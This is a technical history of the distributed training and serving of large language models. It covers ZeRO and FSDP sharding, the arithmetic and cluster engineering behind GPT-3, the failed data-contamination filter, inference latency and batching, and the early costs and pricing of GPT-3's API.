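ZeRO reduces the memory needed for training but not the arithmetic. It doesn't make each GPU much more efficient either. The 100-billion-parameter test ran at 38 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which was 30% of the V100's peak and about what a single V100 reached on a small model in 2019. ZeRO let large models run as efficiently as small ones, with the same delays in fetching data from the GPU's own memory.

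Stage 3 adds another delay, because a GPU cannot start computing a layer until that layer's weights arrive. DeepSpeed avoids most of this delay by fetching weights while the GPU is computing other layers. This works only if the computation takes longer than the fetching.

In the 10-billion-parameter example, the GPUs sit in four DGX-2 servers. If the software sends each piece of data between servers only once, the traffic for a stage 3 step takes about a second. A GPU running at 39 teraFLOP/s spends 1.6 seconds on each sequence, or 12.6 seconds on a batch of eight, so the traffic can finish while the GPU computes. With one sequence per GPU, the traffic takes almost two-thirds as long as the arithmetic, and any imperfection in the schedule leaves GPUs idle. On an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet network, the traffic between servers alone would take 4.8 seconds.

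Wang, Qin and colleagues at Microsoft (2023), in *ZeRO++*, measured both problems. On clusters with slow networks, each GPU did only half as much work as on clusters with fast ones. Small batches also reduced the speed sharply, and they are hard to avoid on thousands of GPUs, because the total batch cannot keep growing without wasting computation. The team made three changes to the traffic between servers:

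- They sent weights in 1 byte instead of 2 for the forward pass.
- They kept a second copy of the weights inside each server, so the backward pass could gather them over the fast links.
- They compressed the gradients to half a byte each, and restored the full precision before adding them up.

Together, these changes cut the traffic between servers to a quarter and made training up to 2.16 times as fast on 384 GPUs. They also reduced the memory savings, since each server now stored extra weights.

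### Fully sharded data parallelism

Stage 3 became a standard tool under the name fully sharded data parallelism, or FSDP. Facebook (2021) released this version and credited Microsoft with popularising the method. Facebook described FSDP as "relatively free of trade-offs", but warned that it worked with only some optimizers and that saving and loading large models was difficult. PyTorch added FSDP to its library in version 1.11, borrowing heavily from Facebook's code, and reported 84 teraFLOP/s per A100 GPU in tests of models with up to a trillion parameters.

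Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *PyTorch FSDP*, describe hybrid sharding, which lets users reduce network traffic by using more memory. The workers divide the model only within a group, such as one server, and each group keeps a complete copy. In the 10-billion-parameter example, dividing the model within a sixteen-GPU server would take 10 GB per worker instead of 2.5 GB, but the weights would travel only over NVLink. Zhao and colleagues also note that in stage 3 generally, a GPU must have room for the full weights of whatever part of the model it is computing. If a single layer is too large, engineers still need tensor parallelism.

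The first version of FSDP sometimes caused sudden peaks in memory use. According to *Chopper* (2025), the second version, FSDP2, fixed this by dividing each weight matrix separately, but this required extra copying before and after each exchange. Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) that this copying took 6.4% of each step for a 70-billion-parameter model with about 8,000 tokens per GPU. The share grows as the number of tokens per GPU falls. It is also larger for mixture-of-experts models, because the workers gather every expert's weights even though each token uses only a few of them. Their replacement for the exchange software shortened training steps by up to 27%.

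Engineers now use sharding only when they have to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training, advises ordinary data parallelism for any model that fits on one card, and FSDP2 or ZeRO's stage 3 for larger ones. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, reports using ordinary data parallelism for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and FSDP, in a mode equivalent to ZeRO's stage 2, for one of 3.7 billion.

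At larger scales, teams combine the method with others that split the network. *TorchTitan* (2024) recommends FSDP alone up to about 512 GPUs. Beyond that, communication delays grow with the number of workers, and it suggests adding tensor parallelism within each server, then pipelines. Earlier, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) described how Microsoft and NVIDIA again combined DeepSpeed with Megatron-LM, this time for a model of 530 billion parameters.

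## GPT-3: training across a cluster

GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG, the largest dense language model published before it. Microsoft's engineers had run a model with 170 billion parameters, but only as a speed test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports GPT-3's test scores at length but covers the engineering in a few sentences. Most of what outsiders know about the training run comes from arithmetic, the paper's list of who did what, OpenAI's posts about its clusters, and one engineer's later recollections.

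### The arithmetic of the run

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. That total counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token, using the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. Brown and colleagues left out the arithmetic of comparing tokens in the attention blocks. In a network this wide it adds only about 3%, by the formula of Narayanan and colleagues.

How long this takes depends on the speed each V100 sustains. The last column is calculated as if the work divided perfectly among 10,000 V100s.

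| Speed of each V100 | Time on one V100 | Time on 10,000 V100s |
|---|---|---|
| 125 teraFLOP/s (theoretical peak) | 80 years | 2.9 days |
| 39 teraFLOP/s (NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-parameter model, 2019) | 255 years | 9.3 days |
| 35 teraFLOP/s (implied by Narayanan and colleagues' estimate) | 288 years | 10.5 days |

A full-size batch contained 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens would take about 94,000 updates. The actual number was somewhat higher because OpenAI started with batches of 32,000 tokens and enlarged them over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens, depending on the model's size. If the increase took 12 billion tokens for GPT-3, it added between 4,000 and 14,000 updates.

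At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of GPT-3 takes up 2.8 TB, or the memory of 88 V100s with 32 GB each. OpenAI probably needed less. The paper credits Prafulla Dhariwal with "the memory optimizations for fully half-precision training", which suggests that OpenAI didn't keep the 4-byte copy of the weights. That would leave 12 bytes per parameter, or 2.1 TB, which fits on 66 V100s. If the optimizer state also used 2-byte numbers, the total would be 1.4 TB, or 44 V100s.

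Brown and colleagues do not explain how far they went, how they kept small weight updates from disappearing when they rounded the weights to 2 bytes, or whether their V100s had 16 or 32 GB. These GPU counts leave no room for activations, so a real copy of the model needed more GPUs.

### Microsoft's supercomputer

OpenAI trained every version of GPT-3 on V100 GPUs, in "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, partly to build such machines, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020). In May 2020, the month the GPT-3 paper appeared, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI. It had more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft ranked it among the top five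 publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI* reported that Microsoft designed and deployed the machine in only six months because it could draw on the data centres and suppliers of its cloud service, Azure.

The announcement does not mention GPT-3 or name the type of GPU, and the paper does not name the cluster. The two descriptions are consistent, and Narayanan and colleagues write, without giving a source, that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 GPUs. But if the cluster in the paper was this supercomputer, training on "part of" it would have used fewer than 10,000 GPUs.

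Each server's network connection ran at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. If each server had eight GPUs, which Microsoft did not specify, each GPU's share was about 6 GB/s, the same as in NVIDIA's 2019 cluster of DGX-2 servers.

### What the paper discloses about splitting the model

Brown and colleagues combined tensor parallelism, which they call "model parallelism within each matrix multiply", with a split across layers to minimise the data sent between servers. The paper does not give how many GPUs held each copy of the model, the schedule by which microbatches moved through the layers, the running time or the speed. OpenAI did not release the training code.

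The team chose GPT-3's depth, width and number of attention heads to run efficiently and spread the load evenly over the GPUs. It had this freedom because earlier work at OpenAI had found that a model's loss depends little on its exact proportions. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads, and a width of 12,288. Because 96 has many divisors, there are many ways to divide the layers and heads evenly among GPUs.

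OpenAI chose the batch size by measuring the gradient noise scale, McCandlish and colleagues' estimate of the largest useful batch, while the models trained. Larger models got larger batches, but the growth was slow:

| Parameters | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|
| 125 million to 760 million | 0.5 million |
| 1.3 and 2.7 billion | 1 million |
| 6.7 and 13 billion | 2 million |
| 175 billion | 3.2 million |

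The largest model had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its batch was 6.4 times as large. The noise scale grows as the loss falls, which also explains why each run started with small batches.

The formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a critical batch size of 3.2 million tokens once the loss falls to about 2.4, and a billion-parameter model reaches a lower loss than that. GPT-3's loss was lower than that of any of the smaller models, so its batch was probably below the critical size for most of training. In that case, a larger batch would have reduced the number of updates without wasting much computation. The formula comes from experiments on different training text, so this is only a rough guide.

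The paper is much more open about the training settings than the GPT-2 paper was. Brown and colleagues give the learning-rate schedule and the way OpenAI fed documents to the model, both of which Connor Leahy had to guess for his copy of GPT-2:

- The learning rate rises over the first 375 million tokens, falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by 260 billion tokens, and then stays there.
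- Every sequence contains the full 2,048 tokens. OpenAI joined short documents end to end, with a marker between them, so that no computation went on empty space.
- The optimizer is Adam, with its settings listed, and the gradients have a maximum overall size.

Sixty percent of GPT-3's training examples came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI started with 45 TB of compressed text from the archive and kept 570 GB, using a simple classifier trained to tell pages like those in its curated collections from ordinary ones.

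One change to the network was to compare each token only with nearby tokens in alternate layers, instead of with all earlier ones. Brown and colleagues do not give a reason for this. It cannot have saved much arithmetic, since attention comparisons are only about 3% of the total. It may have reduced memory use, because a full set of comparisons for one sequence in one layer is about 400 million numbers, or 0.8 GB.

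### Who did the engineering

The contributions list at the end of the paper is the best evidence of how OpenAI divided the labour. Seventeen of the 31 authors worked on training the model at scale:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| The large-scale models, training infrastructure and model-parallel strategies | 7 |
| Tuning OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models efficiently | 6 |
| An early version of the model-parallel strategy | 2 |
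| An early codebase and the half-precision memory work | 1 (also among the 7) |
| Fast GPU kernels | 1 |
| Experiments with loss scaling | 1 |

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. OpenAI's engineers wrote some of their own instead of using the standard ones from NVIDIA and PyTorch.

The early version of the model-parallel strategy shows that OpenAI's engineers replaced their first approach, and they may not have got the split right in one attempt. Six people were listed separately for work on the clusters, which suggests that running the machines was as large a task as dividing the network. The paper also thanks OpenAI's whole infrastructure and supercomputing teams, not all of whose members are authors. The list does not record how long anyone worked, so we cannot calculate person-years from it. Some of the 17 also did other work.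 Dario Amodei, for example, led the whole project.

### Keeping thousands of machines running

OpenAI's clusters ran on Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to machines and restarts the programs when they fail. OpenAI's engineers had spent years making Kubernetes work at this scale. The company's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) lists breakdowns that appeared only as the cluster grew.

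When the cluster reached about 500 machines, researchers' commands began to time out. The engineers added more control servers, which helped only for a while. The cause was the database that records the state of the cluster. It was writing to a disk over the network, and the delay on each write limited it to about a tenth of the disk's capacity. Moving the database to a local disk fixed the problem.

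Once the cluster passed 1,000 machines, the monitoring programs on every machine queried the control servers so often that the database slowed down again. Later the database hit its default size limit of 2 GB and stopped accepting writes. All the machines then failed their health checks, and the software that adds and removes machines selected every worker for shutdown. The engineers raised the limit and added a rule preventing the software from removing more than half of the cluster at once.

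Two machines could exchange 10 to 15 gigabits per second directly, but only about 2 through the standard Kubernetes network layer. In 2018, OpenAI still ran its largest jobs outside Kubernetes.

By January 2021, OpenAI had a cluster of 7,500 machines, which its post *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes as infrastructure for large models like GPT-3. Eric Sigler and Benjamin Chess, who wrote the post, are both listed in the GPT-3 paper's contributions for tuning the clusters. The post came out months after GPT-3, so the details may differ from the original run.

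The biggest jobs used MPI, a long-established standard for programs that run on many machines at once. All the processes in a job belong to one group, and if any of them fails, the whole job halts. The software then restarts it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state. (This is unrelated to activation checkpointing.) If a job used 1,250 servers and each failed once every three years, the job would halt about every 21 hours and lose all the work since the last checkpoint.

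OpenAI therefore tried to find faulty machines before they could stop a job. Some checks ran constantly in the background and monitored for disk, network and GPU errors. But GPUs can also malfunction without reporting an error, so the engineers wrote tests that ran real calculations on them. These tests require exclusive use of the GPU for seconds or minutes. OpenAI ran them on each machine before it joined the cluster and periodically afterward.

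Sharing the cluster was also difficult. If two experiments each needed every machine, Kubernetes might give half to each, and both would wait forever for the rest. The engineers first wrote their own scheduler, but it conflicted with the default one. They later adopted an add-on that starts a job only when there is room for all its parts.

Engineers with experience running large clusters could do all of this work without understanding neural networks. The work was necessary no matter how good the method for splitting the model was.

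### A mistake that was too expensive to fix

Brown and colleagues filtered GPT-3's training text to remove test questions, because a model that has already seen a test can score well from memory. They searched for any sequence of 13 words that also occurred in one of their tests and cut out each match along with about 200 characters around it. OpenAI found a bug in this filter after training GPT-3 and left the model as it was.

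The filter did not work on long documents such as books. The team discovered this when it measured the remaining overlap, and by then it considered retraining too expensive. Another run would have taken 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or at least nine days on 10,000 V100s.

Several language-modelling benchmarks were almost entirely in the training data, so Brown and colleagues dropped them from the paper. For the remaining tests, they compared GPT-3's score on all the questions with its score on those that didn't overlap with the training data. The difference was usually small. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.3%.

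Brown and colleagues concluded that the overlap between the training data and the test sets had little effect on most results. Their comparison is imperfect because the questions that don't overlap may be easier or harder than the others. Retraining the model without the overlapping text would have been a more reliable test.

A team training a small model could fix a bug like this and restart the next day, but mistakes in GPT-3's data or settings were nearly permanent. OpenAI therefore had to find as many as possible on smaller models. It trained seven smaller versions on the same 300 billion tokens, and together these took about a seventh as much computation as the full-size model.

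### What Tom Brown recalled

Tom Brown, the paper's first author, has given two accounts of the work, one soon after the paper and one five years later. In the earlier one, *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown* (Brown, 2020), he said that the project had involved almost all of OpenAI and that its main innovation was making the model very big. He said GPT-3's limitations included the cost of training and running it and the need for a "crazy distributed system", and that all of this was still "very raw".

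He also said the result had been uncertain. The physicists who did OpenAI's scaling research predicted that the loss would keep falling along a straight line on a logarithmic graph as models grew. Before the run, Brown put the odds that GPT-3 would follow that line at about 60%, while the physicists were more confident. Their predictions, together with the signs of general ability in GPT-2, persuaded OpenAI to use about a hundred times as much computation as it had for GPT-2.

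The later account is a 2025 interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*. By then Brown had co-founded Anthropic and was in charge of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on TPUs and moved to GPUs for GPT-3. Brown said it moved partly because PyTorch on GPUs was better than TensorFlow on TPUs, and reliable software let the team try ideas quickly. This fits Leahy's trouble with TPU software.

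Brown also recalled getting his job at OpenAI around 2015. He had warned that his linear algebra was weak but mentioned some experience with distributed systems. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that very few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems. Brown did no machine learning there for his first nine months.

These recollections support both explanations of why others had not built such a model. Brown described scarce skills and immature software. He also said that nobody was spending much on training runs at the time, and that many researchers disliked the approach as inelegant brute force. The scaling results changed his mind and led him to move all his work to scaling.

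The 2025 interview is less reliable on details. In it, Brown said the straight line in the scaling research covered 12 orders of magnitude, but in 2020 he had said seven.

### Why no single method was enough

An estimate of the network traffic shows why it made sense for OpenAI to split GPT-3 in two directions. Suppose each copy of the model uses 96 V100s, in 12 servers of eight, and each server can send 50 GB/s over the network. At 39 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the 96 GPUs take 0.57 seconds to do the arithmetic for one sequence.

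With tensor parallelism alone, all 96 GPUs would share every layer. Each all-reduce sums 2,048 × 12,288 numbers, about 25 million, or 50 MB at 2 bytes each. Each layer needs four all-reduces, so the 96 layers need 384, which sum 19 GB of numbers per sequence. Even if the GPUs in each server first combine their results over NVLink, each server must send about 35 GB over the network. That takes 0.7 seconds, and the NVLink traffic adds another 0.2. The GPUs would spend more time communicating than computing. Each GPU would also hold only one attention head, and GPUs multiply such small matrices inefficiently.

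A pipeline alone would send very little data but leave the GPUs idle most of the time. With one layer on each of 96 GPUs, a layer's weights, gradients and optimizer state would take up 29 of each GPU's 32 GB, at 16 bytes per parameter. The larger problem is that each copy of the model would get too few sequences to keep the pipeline busy. If OpenAI used 10,000 GPUs, it had about 104 copies, and each copy got about 15 of the sequences in a batch. By the idle-time formula, (p − 1) / m, a pipeline with 96 stages and 15 microbatches is idle for more than six times as long as it works.

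Data parallelism alone would not work because no GPU could hold the 2.8 TB. Even with unlimited memory, data parallelism could use at most one GPU per sequence in the batch, or about 1,500.

With the combined method of Narayanan and colleagues, the eight GPUs of each server in the example share their layers by tensor parallelism, and the 12 servers form a pipeline in which each holds eight layers. Data parallelism then adds more copies of the whole arrangement. The total number of GPUs is the product of the three:

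8 GPUs per layer × 12 stages × number of copies

The tensor-parallel traffic now stays on NVLink, where it takes about 0.02 seconds per sequence, or 3% of the time spent on arithmetic. In NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model, the share was at least 13%. GPT-3's share is smaller because its layers are four times as wide, and widening a layer fourfold multiplies its arithmetic by sixteen but its traffic only by four. Between servers, each stage sends 50 MB of activations forward and receives 50 MB of gradients back for every sequence, compared with 35 GB under tensor parallelism alone.

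With 12 stages and 15 microbatches, the remaining idle time is about three-quarters of the working time. With only 16 copies, or 1,536 GPUs, each copy gets about 96 sequences, and the idle time falls to 11%. Using 10,000 GPUs efficiently on a batch of this size is therefore much harder than using 1,500. If OpenAI managed it, how it did so is not public.

### NVIDIA's public account

In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft Research published the first detailed account of how to train a model of GPT-3's size this way. They described their own system, which used newer A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory. OpenAI has not published enough to show how closely its system resembled theirs.

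GPT-3 ran at 140 teraFLOP/s per GPU, 45% of peak, on 1,024 A100s. At that speed, training it on 300 billion tokens would take an estimated 34 days. Training a trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens would take an estimated 84 days on 3,072 A100s. Both training times are projected from measured speeds rather than taken from completed runs.

The percentages include the forward pass that activation checkpointing repeats, which is a quarter of the total arithmetic. Excluding that pass, the GPT-3 run used about 34% of peak, and the trillion-parameter run used about 39%, compared with the team's figure of 52%. Both are modestly higher than the 30% that NVIDIA measured on a single V100 in 2019, and the models are hundreds of times larger.

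Several small improvements added up to that speed:

- Running several simple operations in one kernel made GPT-3 19% faster. The GPU normally loads and stores all the numbers for each operation, such as adding a constant or applying GeLU, and a combined kernel loads them once. On 1,024 GPUs this saves about a week.
- Avoiding repeated messages between servers made it up to 11% faster. After an all-reduce, all eight GPUs in a server hold the same activations, and a simple program would send eight identical copies to the next server. Instead, each GPU sends an eighth, and the receiving GPUs put the pieces together over NVLink.
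- The right microbatch size was worth up to 15%. Larger microbatches use each GPU better but leave fewer of them to fill the pipeline, so the best size differs from model to model.

The team tested the rule of keeping tensor parallelism inside a server by training a model of about 160 billion parameters on 64 A100s with different combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism. Training was fastest with eight pipeline stages and eight GPUs sharing each layer, which is the number of GPUs in a server.

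They also compared their method with stage 3 of ZeRO, without any splitting of the network, on GPT-3 with a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences:

| A100s | ZeRO stage 3: teraFLOP/s per GPU | Training time | Combined method: teraFLOP/s per GPU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 | 90 days | 153 | 84 days |
| 768 | 88 | 74 days | 149 | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 44 | 74 days | 141 | 23 days |

On 384 GPUs the two were nearly equal in speed. As the number of GPUs grew, each one's share of the batch fell from four sequences to one, and with ZeRO the GPUs spent more of their time waiting for weights. ZeRO was no faster on 1,536 GPUs than on 768. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZeRO, because Microsoft's engineers usually combined it with tensor parallelism, as they had for Turing-NLG. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that this might improve its scaling.

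NVIDIA released the code with the paper, so from 2021 a team with about 1,500 A100s could start from working software and expect to train a model of GPT-3's size in a little over three weeks.

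## GPT-3 in use: generating text from a model spread over many chips

GPT-3 needed far fewer chips to run than to train. Running a trained model, called inference, takes only the forward pass, so the GPUs store no gradients or optimizer state and need 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. The weights alone still filled eleven of the largest V100s. The model also had to produce text one token at a time while a user waited, so the time each answer took mattered as well as the total speed, which is all that matters in training. Making answers fast often leaves the chips mostly idle.

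### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the prompt, which is the text the user supplies. All of the prompt's tokens are known from the start, so the GPUs can run them through the model together in one forward pass, as in training.

In the second phase, generation, the model writes the answer. It predicts one token, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass through all the weights to predict the next. The 50th token depends on the 49th, so the GPUs cannot work on both at once.

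For each new token, the attention blocks need the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These stay the same, so the GPUs keep them in a key-value cache. Without it, the model would reprocess the whole text for each new token. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, it would process about 1.5 million tokens instead of 2,000.

### Fitting GPT-3 into memory

At 2 bytes each, GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB, so they need at least eleven V100s with 32 GB each. The cache comes on top. Every layer stores a key and a value for each token, and each of these contains as many numbers as the model's width:

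2 × 96 layers × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes = 4.7 MB per token

A request that fills GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens therefore needs 9.7 GB. Eleven V100s would have only 2 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 400 tokens. Twelve would have 34 GB left, enough for three full-length requests. GPT-3's 96 layers and 96 attention heads also divide evenly by twelve. The real cache may have been smaller, because alternate layers of GPT-3 compare each token only with nearby ones and don't need older keys and values.

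The model's size also limited how OpenAI could test it. Some benchmarks keep their test questions private and require researchers to submit their system to the organisers' server, but GPT-3 was often too large to fit on it. Brown and colleagues managed to submit results for three of these benchmarks, SuperGLUE, TriviaQA and PIQA. For the others, they reported scores on the development questions, which the organisers publish for tuning.

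### A lower bound on the time per token

To produce one token, the GPUs must read every weight from memory. A V100 reads 900 GB/s, so reading all 350 GB of weights takes 389 milliseconds if the GPUs do it one after another. The arithmetic for a token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, is 350 billion FLOP, which a single V100 at peak speed would finish in under 3 milliseconds.

If engineers split the model by layers, as in pipeline parallelism, the second GPU cannot start on a token until the first has finished. Each token then takes 389 milliseconds, however many GPUs there are. The other GPUs can work on other requests in the meantime, but nobody gets an answer sooner. If engineers split the matrices inside each layer, as in tensor parallelism, all the GPUs read their shares at the same time.

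| How the V100s share GPT-3 | Minimum time per token | Minimum time for a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GPUs, split by layers | 389 ms | 3 minutes 14 seconds |
| 12 GPUs, split within layers | 32 ms | 16 seconds |
| 16 GPUs, split within layers | 24 ms | 12 seconds |
| 96 GPUs, split within layers | 4 ms | 2 seconds |

The last row is out of reach in practice, because a split within layers requires two all-reduces per layer, or 192 for each token. The messages are only 25 KB each for one request, but every all-reduce has a startup delay. If that delay were 20 microseconds, it would add almost 4 milliseconds to every token, which would be a small increase on 16 GPUs but would double the time on 96. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reaches the same conclusion for current hardware: in fast inference, this delay adds more time than limited network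 bandwidth does. Bandwidth becomes the larger factor only when messages exceed about 10 MB, or around 400 simultaneous requests for GPT-3.

GPT-3 processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer, because the GPUs load each weight once for the whole prompt but again for every token they generate. At the 39 teraFLOP/s per GPU that NVIDIA measured in training, twelve V100s could process a 1,500-token prompt in about 1.1 seconds. Generating 500 tokens would then take at least 16 seconds.

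### Batching requests

Batching, in which the GPUs generate text for several users in the same pass, lets them use each loaded weight more than once. They must still read a separate cache for every request, but each cache is much smaller than the weights. The table assumes sixteen V100s that share every layer, with each request near the 2,048-token limit.

| Requests in the batch | Minimum time per token for each user | Tokens per second in total | GPU-seconds per 1,000 tokens | Share of peak arithmetic speed |
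|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 40 | 400 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 27 ms | 148 | 108 | 3% |
| 16 | 35 ms | 457 | 35 | 8% |

Processing sixteen requests at once instead of one cuts the cost per token to about an eleventh, but each user's text takes 40% longer to generate. Sixteen is the limit because the weights and sixteen full caches take up 505 of the 512 GB of memory. Even with sixteen requests, the GPUs would run at only 8% of their peak arithmetic speed, compared with about 30% in training.

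Batching also makes people wait before their text starts. If a new request arrives every half second and the server holds them until it has sixteen, the first user waits 7.5 seconds. Answers also differ in length, so in a simple system the short ones finish early and leave their places in the batch empty until the longest is done. Software can reduce both problems by letting a new request take a finished one's place between tokens, though the GPUs then have to process the new prompt while also generating the other users' tokens.

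### What 0.4 kilowatt-hours means

Brown and colleagues estimate that generating 100 pages with GPT-3 takes on the order of 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or about 4 cents' worth at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The estimate covers only energy, so it doesn't show that the model was cheap or quick to run.

When OpenAI began charging in October 2020, $100 bought 2 million tokens, which the company equated to 3,000 pages, according to Tech Monitor (2020). At that rate, 100 pages cost $3.33, over 80 times the price of the electricity used to generate them. OpenAI's price also had to cover the chips, the hours when they were mostly idle, and the staff.

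The estimate does not give the speed either. Sixteen V100s drawing 300 watts each would use 0.4 kilowatt-hours in five minutes, so to write 100 pages, or about 67,000 tokens, with that energy, they would have to produce 220 tokens per second. The table above allows only 40 per second for a single request, so this hardware could match the energy estimate only with a batch of six or seven. One user who asked for 100 pages in a row would wait almost half an hour even at the minimum of 25 milliseconds per token.

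### AI Dungeon: the cost of handing out GPT-2

GPT-2 was small enough for people to run their own copies, and AI Dungeon 2, one of the first popular products built on it, ran up a large bill just from sending those copies out. Nick Walton, a researcher in a deep learning laboratory at Brigham Young University, had the idea for a text adventure game at a hackathon in March 2019. A couple of thousand people played the first version. According to its release post, AI Dungeon 2 (2019), the second version used the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to write the story and respond to whatever the player typed. Walton released it on 5 December 2019, a month after OpenAI released the model's weights.

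Players ran the game on Google Colab, which lets people run code on Google's machines for free. The computing therefore cost Walton nothing, but each new session downloaded the 5 GB model. Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that the downloads ran up more than $20,000 in bandwidth charges within a few days. His posts, relayed in a forum thread from the time, *AI Dungeon 2*, put the cost at 30 to 40 cents per player and $10,000 a day. At that cost per player, $20,000 pays for 50,000 to 67,000 downloads.

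Walton shut the game down until volunteers set up a peer-to-peer system that let players download the model from one another. His team then turned the game into a start-up with web and mobile apps and ran the model on its own servers. The team planned a paid version to cover the cost.

Distributing GPT-3 this way would have been impractical even if OpenAI had released it. At Walton's rate, each download of the 350 GB of weights would have cost $21 to $28, and the player would have needed a dozen of the best GPUs to run the model.

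### OpenAI's GPT-3 service

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users on 11 June 2020 through an API, which lets a program send a prompt over the internet and get text back. Access began as a private beta for approved users. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the weights. The revenue would pay for research, the company could cut off people who misused the model, and only large companies could have afforded to run the models and had the expertise to deploy them. OpenAI's own researchers had also begun using the API so that they could work on machine learning instead of "distributed systems problems".

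The only published figures for GPT-3's early speed are second-hand. TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's co-founder, reports that the model at first took 150 to 250 milliseconds per token, and that engineers cut this to about 50 before the API went live. At three-quarters of a word per token, the initial speed was 180 to 300 words per minute, roughly as fast as people read. V100s could not have reached either speed if the model were split only by layers. If OpenAI used V100s and 2-byte weights, at least eight GPUs had to share every layer to reach 50 milliseconds.

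Early users still found GPT-3 slow. minimaxir (2020), a developer who had built popular tools for GPT-2, wrote in July 2020 that output could take so long that users might wonder whether the model was broken. The API could send text as the model wrote it, which helped in creative uses. But a program that needs a complete answer must wait for the last token, and 500 tokens at 50 milliseconds each take 25 seconds. Unusable answers lengthened the wait. minimaxir judged 30 to 40% of GPT-3's jokes usable, up from 5 to 10% with GPT-2, so a user might need about three attempts to get one. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company ran the model or how far it could scale.

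Approved testers used the API for free until October, as TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy* (2020) reported. OpenAI then offered these plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Tokens included | Price per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | free | 100,000, or three months' use | – |
| Create | $100 | 2 million | 5 cents |
| Build | $400 | 10 million | 4 cents |

OpenAI also offered larger customers a plan with individual terms. Extra tokens on the Create plan cost 8 cents per 1,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API*.

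OpenAI charged for the tokens in the prompt as well as those in the answer, so some applications cost much more than their output alone would have. Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI, a free website that used GPT-3 to write short texts on any topic. He told Tech Monitor that the site had produced 613 million characters, which would have cost about $6,000. The prompts probably tripled the bill, to almost $18,000.

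Andrew Mayne, who had early access to GPT-3 and joined OpenAI that summer, decided not to launch a chat application he had built. In *Why I Didn't Launch AI Channels*, he blames speed and cost, not the model's intelligence. Paying five or six cents to summarise an 800-word news article made sense for a business. But keen users of a chat program could easily use millions of tokens a week, and at 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, every million cost $60.

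By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and OpenAI generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That is about 6 billion tokens a day, or 69,000 per second. Generating all of them with the largest model would have taken at least 2,400 V100s with requests in batches of sixteen, or 28,000 with one request at a time. The actual number of V100s was probably lower, because the API also offered smaller models.

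Capacity was still a problem in August 2022, when OpenAI (2022) logged intermittent failures of one of its largest models "due to load" while engineers moved capacity to it from elsewhere. The launch of ChatGPT that November overloaded almost every system, including the login page. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman recalled that the company was serving users with fairly inefficient GPU programs while its researchers already had faster ones. A group of engineers rushed to move the faster versions into use.

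### Would running costs limit larger models?

GPT-3's price started an argument about whether much larger models would ever be affordable to use. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the API price of 6 cents for 750 words to estimate that a model with a thousand times as many parameters would cost $60 for the same text, about as much as a good human writer. The post also disputes the assumption that a lab could immediately run unlimited cheap copies of a human-level AI once it had trained one, because running billions of them would require many new supercomputers.

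The post exaggerates when it says GPT-3 takes hundreds of GPUs just to fit in memory, as eleven or twelve V100s are enough. Its claim about a model a thousand times larger is more accurate, since the weights would take up 350 TB and need 11,000 V100s, slightly more GPUs than Microsoft's supercomputer for OpenAI had.

Engineers could use fewer GPUs by keeping the weights in ordinary memory and loading each layer when it is needed. One commenter pointed out that a GPU can load the next layer while computing the current one, which avoids much of the delay, but noted that the connection to ordinary memory carries only about 16 GB/s. At that speed, loading GPT-3's weights into a single GPU takes 22 seconds for every token. This may be acceptable for large overnight batches, but it is too slow for conversation.

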